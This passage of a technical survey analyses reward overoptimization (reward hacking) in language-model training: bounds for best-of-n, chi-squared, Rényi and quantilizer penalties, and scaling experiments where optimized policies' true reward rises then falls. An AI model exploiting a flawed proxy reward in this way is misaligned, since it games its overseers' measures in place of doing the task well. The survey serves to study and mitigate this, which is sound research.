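The first term covers the chance that none of the n draws is what the comparator would have produced. Best-of-n gets at least as high a proxy reward as any other rule that picks from the same draws, including one that tries to imitate π*, and such an imitation fails with probability roughly C/n. The second term covers the error in the proxy reward. Best-of-n raises no probability by more than a factor of n, so its coverage coefficient is at most n, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its mean error is at most √(nε²).

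More draws shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The best n is about (RC/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a loss of about (RCε²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. This is worse than the lower bound when ε is small. Cutting the lower bound to a tenth takes a tenfold reduction in ε, while cutting the best-of-n guarantee to a tenth takes a 32-fold reduction.

Huang and colleagues also prove that both the growth with n and the slower rate occur in the worst case. The growth appears, for example, when a group of outputs with total probability 1/n is worse than all others by δ but scores slightly higher under the learned reward. The mean squared error ε² is then about δ²/n, so δ is about ε√n, and best-of-n returns one of these outputs about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.01, the average loss is about 0.06 for n = 100 and 0.32 for n = 2,500.

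But the two losses come from different reward models. The one built for n = 100 has δ = 0.1, and its loss never exceeds 0.1, however large n becomes. The example in the proof of the slower rate is also chosen after n is fixed, so the proof applies to a developer who chooses n from ε and C alone. It doesn't show how well a developer could do by tuning n on answers with known true reward.

Best-of-n has a better guarantee if C∞, the largest ratio π*(y)/π0(y), is not much larger than C. The loss can then be as low as √(C∞ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. The two coefficients are equal when answers are either right or wrong and π* is π0 restricted to the right ones. But if the true reward is standard normal and π* is its exponential tilt with λ = 1, C is 2.7 and C∞ is infinite.

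Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, extend this kind of analysis to soft best-of-n. Their comparator always gives an output with the highest true reward. Let C_V and C_U be one divided by the reference probability of the outputs with the highest true reward and the highest proxy reward. If the proxy reward reaches R, the loss is at most

√ε_λ (√C_U + √C_V) + 2R √(½ log(1 + (C_U − 1)/n)) + log(C_V)/λ.

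The quantity ε_λ = (1/λ) log E[exp(λX²)] is an average squared error that gives more weight to large errors as λ grows. It approaches the mean squared error as λ goes to 0, and the square of the largest error for ordinary best-of-n. Lowering λ therefore reduces the first term but increases the last, which suggests that an intermediate λ is best when the reward model is poor.

The formula is weak support for that conclusion because Aminian and colleagues compare upper bounds rather than actual losses. For ordinary best-of-n with unlimited draws, their bound is the largest error times (√C_U + √C_V), which is at least twice the largest error, the limit already derived for argmax. They also ran a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and used another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell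 at large n, and a softer choice among the draws reduced the fall.

### The penalty that produces the linear sampler

The Cauchy-Schwarz bound suggests penalizing the chi-squared divergence directly, since this limits the mean error whatever form the error takes. The objective becomes

E_π[U] − (1/(2λ)) χ²(π‖π0).

In terms of the factor g, this is E[gU − (g − 1)²/(2λ)], to be maximized subject to g ≥ 0 and E[g] = 1. With a Lagrange multiplier ν for the second condition, setting the derivative to zero gives g = 1 + λ(U − ν) wherever this is positive, and g = 0 elsewhere. Writing t for ν − 1/λ,

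π(y) = π0(y) λ(U(y) − t) if U(y) > t, and 0 otherwise.

The condition E[g] = 1 determines the threshold t. If all scores are non-negative and λ = 1/E[U], the threshold is zero and the policy is the linear sampler, π0(y)U(y)/E[U]. Linear sampling is therefore the exact solution of a maximization problem, as the exponential tilt is, but with a chi-squared penalty instead of a KL penalty. As λ grows, the chi-squared optimum drops more and more low-scoring outputs until it becomes argmax.

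This also explains why the linear sampler depends on the arbitrary zero of the reward. Adding a constant c to every score raises t by c and leaves the chi-squared optimum at a given λ unchanged. But it changes the linear sampler, which then corresponds to λ = 1/(E[U] + c) and so optimizes more weakly when c is positive.

As long as t is below the lowest score, no output drops out, and g equals 1 + λ(U − E[U]). The mean true reward is then

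E_π[V] = E[V] + λ Cov(V, U),

with the covariance taken over reference outputs. Under the exponential tilt this covariance gives only the initial slope. Under the chi-squared penalty it gives the slope all the way to the point where outputs start to drop out, so a test on reference outputs predicts the whole of that range. If the lowest score is zero, the linear sampler lies exactly at its end.

The effect appears in the earlier example with ordinary outputs (true reward 1), good outputs (true reward 2) and rare defective outputs (true reward 0). Each cell gives the share of defective outputs, with the mean true reward in parentheses.

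| Chi-squared penalty | Probability 0.001, score 4 | Probability 0.001, score 20 | Probability one in a billion, score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.4% (1.19) | 2.0% (1.17) | 2 in 100 million (1.19) |
| λ = 10 | 3.0% (1.94) | 19% (1.62) | 2 in 10 million (2.00) |
| λ = 100 | 21% (1.58) | 100% (0) | 2 in a million (2.00) |

Overoptimization still occurs with the chi-squared penalty, but much more is needed to cause it. At its best λ, the exponential tilt reached only 1.25 in the first version and 1.10 in the second. The chi-squared factor grows only linearly with the score, so the policy gains more from good outputs before defective ones dominate. In the third version, the exponential tilt at λ = 1 gave a defective output 13% of the time, while with the chi-squared penalty such outputs are extremely rare even at λ = 100.

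### Drawing from the chi-squared optimum

Huang and colleagues turn this policy into an algorithm that needs no training. It draws n outputs from π0 and finds the t for which the average of λ(U − t), counting negative values as zero, is 1 over the sample. It then goes through a set of draws, accepts each with probability equal to its factor divided by the largest possible factor, and returns the first output accepted.

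With enough draws, the loss is at most a constant times

√(Cε²) + C/λ + λε².

Setting λ = √C/ε makes all three terms equal to √(Cε²), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. The number of draws no longer controls the strength of optimization. Once n reaches about λR, up to a logarithmic factor, extra draws only bring the output distribution closer to its target, and the guarantee still holds. Drawing from the exponential tilt with the same accept-or-reject method can take about exp(λR) draws. For λ = 10 and R = 1, that is about 22,000 draws instead of about ten.

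The right λ still depends on ε and C, which a developer may not know. Huang and colleagues also note that performance can decline as n grows if it starts out better than the guarantee requires.

The main experiment used GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, with about 20,000 stored answers per problem. It compared the chi-squared algorithm with best-of-8192 for four language models and four reward models. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw, first for the chi-squared algorithm and then for best-of-n.

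| Language model | OASST reward model (1.4B) | Gemma-based (2B) | Llama-based (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9 / −5.6 | +5.6 / +4.1 | +12.0 / +12.1 | +12.4 / +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3 / −3.1 | +1.3 / +1.2 | +5.4 / +5.7 | +4.8 / +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2 / −12.1 | +25.4 / +22.5 | +57.3 / +58.3 | +53.2 / +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2 / −4.4 | +14.4 / +11.5 | +27.5 / +27.4 | +29.7 / +30.5 |

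With the weakest reward model, best-of-8192 did worse than a single draw for every language model, while the chi-squared algorithm avoided this damage. With the strongest, best-of-n beat the chi-squared algorithm in all four cases, by a wide margin with Mistral-7B. The setup also favored the chi-squared algorithm, because the researchers chose the best λ for it but left n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is well chosen, and they suspect this is because answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, which makes C and C∞ equal. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the chi-squared penalty protects against too many draws, but it provides little evidence that the penalty improves on a well-tuned best-of-n.

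### Correlation in place of squared error

Mean squared error changes when someone rescales the reward, even though a rescaled reward can be just as useful. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the correlation r between true and proxy reward on reference outputs instead. They define reward hacking as optimization that ends with a lower mean true reward than the reference policy's. Let σ_U and σ_V be the standard deviations of the two rewards under π0, and let a = (E_π[U] − E[U])/σ_U be the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations. If r is positive, then

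(E_π[V] − E[V])/σ_V ≥ (1/r) (a − √((1 − r²) χ²(π‖π0))).

This holds because the standardized proxy reward equals r times the standardized true reward plus a remainder. The remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its mean can rise by at most the square root in the formula, so any further gain in proxy reward must come from true reward.

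The bound suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus σ_U √(1 − r²) times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The penalty is weaker when the proxy correlates better with the true reward. In the defective-output example, the correlation is 0.92 when defective outputs score 4 and 0.34 when they score 20, so the penalty is more than twice as strong in the second case, relative to the spread of the proxy's scores.

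Keeping track of the part of g that is proportional to U gives a sharper version:

(E_π[V] − E[V])/σ_V ≥ r a − √((1 − r²)(χ² − a²)).

For a chi-squared optimum that has not yet reduced any output's probability to zero, χ² equals a² and the gain in true reward is ra, so any positive correlation guarantees an improvement, as the covariance formula also shows. The guarantee no longer holds when a policy moves probability in ways unrelated to the score, because that increases χ² without increasing a.

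Laidlaw and colleagues mainly study tasks with many steps, where there may be no policy that can reweight situations in exactly this way. They show that when there is none, an improvement is hard to guarantee. Their theorem uses the divergence between occupancy measures, the distributions of situations and actions that two policies produce over time, whereas RLHF usually penalizes differences in each individual choice. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer, but over many steps small differences can accumulate. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its choices but drove blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

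The choice between these two distributions mattered more in that simulator than the choice between divergences. True reward, in thousands, was −72.6 for the reference policy and −599 for unpenalized training. A KL penalty on single choices gave −73.4, and penalties on occupancy gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared. In the RLHF experiment, the reference policy scored 16.37 on the gold reward, unpenalized training 9.16, the KL penalty 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94. These are medians of five runs, and the standard deviation of 0.27 for the KL runs is larger than the gap between the two penalties. The reported results for each method also use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a developer could not identify without access to the true reward.

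### From chi-squared to a hard cap

Rényi divergences connect the KL and chi-squared penalties and extend beyond both. The divergence of order α, for α > 1, is

D_α(π‖π0) = log E[g^α] / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, at α = 2 it is log(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest factor g. Zhang and colleagues solve for the policy with the highest mean proxy reward at a fixed D_α. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow argmax, the factor is proportional to

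(U − t)^(1/(α − 1)) above a threshold t, and zero below it.

At order 2, this is the straight line of the chi-squared optimum. Higher orders flatten it, and as the order goes to infinity, every output above the threshold gets the same factor. The policy is then π0 restricted to the top 1/M of its outputs by score, where M is the largest factor allowed. Taylor proposed this rule in 2016 and called it a quantilizer, and Laidlaw and colleagues mention it as another approach to reward hacking.

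The safety guarantee of a quantilizer takes one line. For any non-negative cost c(y), since g never exceeds M,

E_π[c] = E[g c] ≤ M E[c].

If π0 causes some kind of disaster once in a million outputs, a quantilizer with M = 100 causes it at most once in 10,000, even if an adversary chose the scores. The guarantee requires only that π0 itself is safe enough, so it doesn't depend on an estimate of the reward model's error.

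The next table gives the highest mean true reward that each penalty can reach at any strength in the defective-output example. Defective outputs have probability 0.001.

| Penalty | Factor at score u above the threshold | Defective score 4 | Defective score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (no threshold) | proportional to exp(λu) | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Chi-squared, order 2 | proportional to u − t | 1.94 | 1.68 |
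| Rényi, order 3 | proportional to √(u − t) | 1.97 | 1.92 |
| Cap on the largest factor | constant | 1.98 | 1.98 |

Penalties that make the size of a score matter less reduce the effect of exaggerated scores. The usual objection is that they also limit the gain from correct scores. Suppose the rare outputs that score 20 really are worth 20. The exponential tilt at λ = 1 then produces them almost every time, for a mean true reward of nearly 20, while a quantilizer with M = 10 has a mean of 2.18. If an excellent output has probability one in a billion under π0, making it common requires an M of about a billion, which makes the worst-case guarantee useless against almost any disaster. Quantilizers are thus useful where π0 already produces very good outputs much more often than very bad ones. This condition is harder to meet over a sequence of choices, because if an agent quantilizes each of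 six successive steps with M = 10, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of a million.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on D_α controls the mean score even when heavy tails defeat a limit on KL divergence. If the scores satisfy their tail condition with parameter θ, the gain in mean proxy reward grows at most in proportion to (D_α + c)^(1/θ), plus a constant, where c depends on α and θ. A simpler argument covers order 2 and needs only a finite variance:

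E_π[U] − E[U] ≤ σ_U √χ²(π‖π0).

This inequality also covers power laws with finite variance. In the earlier power-law example, a policy raised the mean score by 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. That policy's chi-squared divergence is about 100 million, so any ordinary chi-squared limit would rule it out. Neither bound extends to true reward, and the theorem on best-of-n doesn't either.

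To test the penalties, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, for up to 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning. A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger one with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. They made the proxy reward heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. At power 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. The transformation keeps the order of the scores, so it would not affect best-of-n or argmax.

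With a KL penalty and heavy-tailed scores, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept increasing. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed random noise to the scores, instead of transforming them, produced the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues plot these results from evaluations on 128 held-out prompts.

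The pattern agrees with the theory, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the penalty's form from the effect of its strength. All runs used a penalty coefficient of 1, and the Rényi divergence of a given policy from π0 never decreases as the order increases. The higher-order penalties were therefore at least as strong as the KL penalty for every departure from π0. A larger coefficient on the KL penalty might also have prevented some of the collapse.

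### Win rate instead of mean reward

The unfavorable result for best-of-n depends on measuring success by mean true reward. Sriraman and Block instead measure it by win rate, the probability that the chosen output has a higher true reward than a random reference output, counting ties as half. They argue that this is closer to practice because developers train and evaluate most reward models on comparisons and never observe a numerical true reward. Their measure of error, written d here, is again the rate at which the learned and true rewards disagree about the order of two reference outputs.

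Under these measures, the loss of best-of-n against a comparator π* is, up to a constant factor, at most

n d log(1/d) + E_M(π*‖π0), with M = n/log(1/d).

Here E_M is the sum of π*(y) − Mπ0(y) over the outputs for which this is positive. It measures the part of the comparator π* that a policy cannot reproduce if it gives each output at most M times its probability under π0. For any algorithm, there is a case in which the loss is at least a constant times the smallest value of Md + E_M over all M. Best-of-n with the right n matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor, so no other algorithm can have a substantially better worst-case guarantee.

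The two conclusions are compatible because worst-case examples for mean reward rely on rare outputs whose true reward is very different from the rest, and these outputs barely affect a win rate. Suppose the defective outputs in the running example still have probability 0.001 and a score above 2, but their true reward is −100 instead of 0. Best-of-38 still wins 91% of its comparisons, and n = 38 still gives the highest win rate. But its mean true reward falls from 1.91 to −1.8, and the best n for mean reward falls from 38 to 1. Win rate is a reasonable measure unless a few outputs could do great harm.

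When answers are either right or wrong, the win rate is a linear function of accuracy, so the two measures agree. This fits the GSM8K results, where the chi-squared algorithm had no clear advantage over a well-tuned best-of-n.

A small squared error does not imply a small d, because tiny random errors can reorder many nearly equal answers. Sriraman and Block prove that a small d does not guarantee a small loss in mean true reward either.

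Drawing too many outputs is still harmful when performance is measured by win rate, because the term n d log(1/d) grows with n. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block penalize E_M(π‖π0), and the best policy under this penalty is the quantilizer. Drawing n outputs and returning a random one from the top n/M closely approximates the quantilizer. The win-rate loss of this procedure is at most a constant times E_M(π*‖π0) + Md + 1/n, which does not grow with n.

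They also prove that the chi-squared algorithm's win rate can be lower than the quantilizer's by an arbitrarily large factor, even with the best λ. If defective outputs score 200 in the running example, the order of the outputs is the same as before, so d is unchanged. But the scores now have a negative covariance with both true reward and win rate. Every chi-squared penalty then gives a win rate below the reference policy's 50%, while a quantilizer with M = 10 wins 94% of the time.

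### Errors that are not the worst possible

Two reward models with the same ε can behave in opposite ways, and a worst-case bound has to hold for the more harmful one. Suppose the true reward V and the error X are independent standard normal variables, so that ε = 1. At n = 1,000, the Cauchy-Schwarz bound on the mean error of best-of-n is √1000, or about 32, while the actual mean error and the gain in mean true reward are both 2.3. At n = 1,000,000, the bound is 1,000 and the actual mean error is 3.4. The bound grows without limit as n increases, even though extra draws never lower the mean true reward in this example.

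A procedure with a better worst-case guarantee can also do worse with a particular reward model. In the results with ArmoRM and Mistral-7B, the algorithm with the better guarantee gained 53% in accuracy, while best-of-n gained 64%. For one GSM8K problem, with answers from another language model, Huang and colleagues found that ArmoRM scored the best correct answer above every incorrect one. On such a problem, best-of-n can only improve as n increases. They acknowledge that their assumptions may be too pessimistic in cases like this, and that their algorithm may be too conservative when a reward model already scores good answers too low.

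The guarantees also do not determine the n or λ at which a given reward model starts to do harm, because they hold only up to constant factors and compare a procedure with an idealized comparator.

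## Scaling studies of best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a known true reward

To find the point at which a particular reward model starts to do harm, researchers need the true reward of many thousands of optimized outputs, and collecting that many human judgments is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a gold reward in place of human judgments. Many later experiments copy their design.

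### One reward model trained to imitate another

The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for OpenAI's InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used it to label the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both rewards. As optimization increased, the gold reward first rose and then fell.

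The gold reward follows a smooth curve only after averaging over many prompts, and on a single prompt it can be much less regular. One prompt was a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a rambling answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. Some of this variation is chance, because each result is a single selected answer rather than an average, but the expected true reward can also change direction more than once as n grows.

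The gold and proxy models come from the same family. If both overrate the same answers, their shared error counts as true reward, and the experiment may understate the loss of quality that people would see.

### The two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and let R(d) be the gain in gold reward. Gao and colleagues found, by trying out different formulas, that the following fit well:

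R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the procedure and the reward model, and β is unrelated to the strength of any penalty. For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain is back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak lies at

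log d = α/β − 1,

where the gain is βd. The gain returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. If best-of-n peaks at n = 100, the first formula puts the return to the reference level at about 5 million draws. If reinforcement learning peaks at 30 nats, the second puts it at about 222 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). It still predicted the gold reward well when they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated from low to high divergence, but this is weaker evidence because they had already seen the high-divergence data when they chose the formula.

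Neither formula holds for all d. The first falls without limit as d grows, whereas real best-of-n ends at argmax, which has a finite gold reward. The second has an infinite slope at d = 0. If gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, no policy can gain more than √2 d, so the formula predicts impossibly large gains near d = 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the infinite slope and report that removing it by replacing log d with log(1 + d) made extrapolation much worse.

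In the jointly normal model, true reward grows in proportion to √KL and never declines. This corresponds to fits with β = 0 and α roughly √2 times the correlation between gold and proxy reward, since Gao and colleagues scale the gold reward to unit variance. A positive β measures the departure from that model. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the outputs away from those the proxy was trained on. This is plausible, but the fits cannot establish it, because true reward also rises and then falls when the proxy's scores are noisiest for average outputs, even if every answer resembles the reward model's training data.

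Larger proxies did better in a predictable way. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit all proxy sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. The divergence at the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small improvements can move the peak a long way. Raising α/β by 0.5 multiplies the divergence at the peak by e, or about 2.7.

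More comparisons also helped, but only above roughly 2,000; with fewer, the proxies barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

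### How far the trained policies were from the exponential tilt

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the outputs and to overoptimize. PPO was therefore not producing the exponential tilt, which reaches any given mean proxy reward at the lowest possible divergence and so would have needed no more than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward but still add to the divergence. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization between methods.

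The two procedures look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. PPO had a larger gap between the two rewards at first but then peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n. Some similarity is expected, because procedures that reweight outputs by proxy score alone all have the same mean gold reward at each score. The remaining difference could come from a different spread of scores, or from PPO favoring some outputs over others with the same score.

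In one experiment, strengthening the KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as expected if the penalty brings PPO closer to the tilt. But the gold reward at that divergence did not measurably improve, so the extra proxy reward was essentially all error. The penalty made training settle at a lower divergence, which affected the gold reward in the same way as stopping an unpenalized run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

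Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs because it only widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The fitted curve describes policies on the way to argmax, so it does not test the exponential tilt at any λ. PPO limits how much the policy can change in each update, which indirectly slows its departure from π0. They do not know why this indirect limit seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

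### Direct alignment, where training cannot miss the tilt

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts by solving the formula for the exponential tilt for the score:

U(y) = (1/λ) log(π(y)/π0(y)) + constant.

The constant does not affect Bradley-Terry fitting, so a developer can substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The trained policy is by definition the exact tilt of this implicit reward. Training does not optimize a separate reward, so any fall in the policy's quality must come from error in the implicit reward.

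In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with other loss functions (IPO and SLiC), each at seven values of λ. They measured the win rate by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With larger values of λ, it peaked after about a quarter of the training data and then declined. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

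Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form they found for best-of-n, fit about as well, so the data don't show that the logarithm is specific to training rather than selection. The win rates also don't measure a known true reward, because GPT-4 did not supply the preferences that the models learned from.

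Rafailov and colleagues trace the errors to outputs that appear in no comparison. Suppose there are three possible answers, A beats B in one comparison, and B beats A in another. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. That can mean 50% each, or almost nothing each with nearly everything going to C, which nobody has judged. PPO would sample C and get a score for it, but DPO gets no signal about it. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

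Penalizing long answers did not remove the decline, so exploiting length is only part of the problem. *RePO* (2025) found a similar pattern in a direct alignment method without a reference policy, where win rates rose with moderate filtering of the training pairs and fell when the filtering became too aggressive.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers often collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their formula. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same in each, the total gain is

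k (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With four rounds, this is 1.39βd more than with one. With k rounds, the best total distance and the gain at the peak are both k times as large as with one, so the formula predicts no diminishing returns from adding rounds, although the researchers expect it to fail when k is too large.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model, using a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 70 million or 160 million. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and ended below zero. Later rounds narrowed the gap between proxy and gold reward, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and slight overoptimization remained after the fourth.

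The best results came from restarting each round at the original reference policy and training the reward model on all comparisons so far. Continuing from the latest policy, which is closer to what the formula assumes, worked worst. These policies never recovered after a second round of overoptimization, and their mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. The formula also predicts losses if every round runs far past its own peak, so this result does not contradict it. But the result shows that new feedback may not repair an overoptimized policy.

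Some of the improvement probably came from more data. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts, which is below the threshold of 2,000 in Gao and colleagues' experiments, though those used different models. But reward models trained on only the newest comparisons also avoided the first round's collapse, so fresh comparisons helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

Wolf and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty. Its coefficient of 0.0001 corresponds to λ = 10,000, so a divergence of 200 nats subtracted only 0.02 points from the reward. Like the unpenalized runs, these runs don't test a moderate exponential tilt.

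### Better reward models and better judges

A downturn does not always appear within the range of an experiment. *APLOT* (2025) describes a training method that adapts how far apart a reward model should score two answers. In a best-of-n test on 300 unfamiliar prompts, with a gold model of 27 billion parameters, the gold reward rose over the whole tested range of KL divergence, though it could still peak at a higher divergence.

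Predicting which reward model will be robust to optimization is harder. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are about equally robust, regardless of model size or amount of training data. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a case in which held-out accuracy ranks reward models in the wrong order. They studied judges, which are language models that read two stories and name the better one. A judge with 32 billion parameters served as the gold standard, and judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its choices on pairs of human-written stories. Some judges answered immediately, while others reasoned first.

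The reasoning judges were more accurate than the immediate judges at every size. The researchers then trained policies on the judges' verdicts, using DPO with fresh pairs of stories from the current policy. But the policies trained with immediate judges reached higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings. When the policy and judges had 4 billion parameters, quality under the gold judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961 with the immediate judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. (Elo ratings summarize wins and losses in pairwise comparisons.) The policy trained with the reasoning judge then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, its stories at the peak would beat its later ones about 85% of the time.

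The result fits the covariance formula, in which accuracy on ordinary outputs determines only the first step of optimization. It is weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because the two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as format. In addition, the gold judge answers immediately and had the same kind of training as the immediate judges, so it may share some of their errors, which would make their policies look better than they are. Raychev and colleagues report that a small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

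### How much the number of comparisons matters

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias (2026) derive one from a simple model. Possible responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The learner sees M comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. If the policy may diverge from the reference policy by at most K nats, its gain in mean true reward is at most

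σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit in K is the entropy inequality for normal rewards. The limit in M follows from counting the compared responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The learner has no information about any other response, so choosing one yields only the average reward. Even someone who knew the exact rewards of the compared responses could do no better than choose the best of them, and the maximum of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log N). Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons, a reference policy and a proxy that attain a gain of this order.

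Data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. With p = 1 and no limit on divergence, the bound is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%. The bound also implies that there is nothing to gain from raising the divergence budget K much beyond log(pM). It predicts a plateau rather than a decline, because a learner that used its data perfectly would never overoptimize on average.

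To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest mean gold reward that best-of-n or the exponential tilt reached at any strength. They then fitted these maxima with a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). The fits explained 95% to 99% of the variance, much more than fits with M or √M.

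The evidence for the square root is weaker. These are the shares of variance explained for the smallest proxy, with exact labels and with random Bradley-Terry labels:

| Labels | Procedure | √(log M) | log M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| Exact | Tilt | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Random | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| Random | Tilt | 0.947 | 0.949 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and with random labels log M fits slightly better. The two formulas are hard to distinguish because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M over the tested range. For ten amounts of data spaced as in the experiment, a straight line explains 99.8% of its variance. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, √(log M) did fit significantly better. The experiment supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth much more firmly than it supports the exact formula.

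The theorem also does not fully explain the measured growth. Best-of-8192 has a divergence of 8 nats. If p = 1, log(1 + 2pM) passes 8 at about 1,500 comparisons, and the bound then depends only on K. But the measured peak kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. This does not contradict the theorem, since gains can rise below an upper bound, but data would remain the limiting factor over the whole range only if p were below about 0.005. Nobody has measured p. It represents a reward model's ability to generalize, which the theoretical model otherwise leaves out by assuming that comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the data. Taken literally, the theoretical model would predict no gain on new prompts with new responses.

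Best-of-n and tilting gave almost identical fits, which suggests that the height of the peak depends on data in the same way for both. But the researchers chose the best strength separately for each procedure, so the fits can't be used to compare the procedures past the peak. Both procedures also drew on the same finite pool, so errors much rarer than one in 8,192 are unlikely to show up. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies to future work.

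### What training can do that selection cannot

Wolf and colleagues' policies reached divergences of 200 nats and more. At 200 nats, a typical output is about e^200, or 10^87, times as likely as it was under π0. A 200-token answer reaches this factor if each token becomes, on average, only 2.7 times as likely as before. No feasible best-of-n can match this, because it can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of n, and n was only 60,000 even in Gao and colleagues' largest run.

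Training moves so far from π0 because each update changes what the policy samples next. An answer that π0 would never produce in practice can become common through small steps, each raising the score a little. A safe result for best-of-n, or for a tilt computed on a pool, is therefore limited evidence that a long training run with the same reward model will be safe.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) provides some evidence that these unfamiliar answers cause part of the harm. The experiments used a gold model, proxies of three sizes and a 7-billion-parameter language model. A training algorithm that discourages responses outside the reward model's training distribution produced fewer such responses and reduced overoptimization more than the baseline methods.

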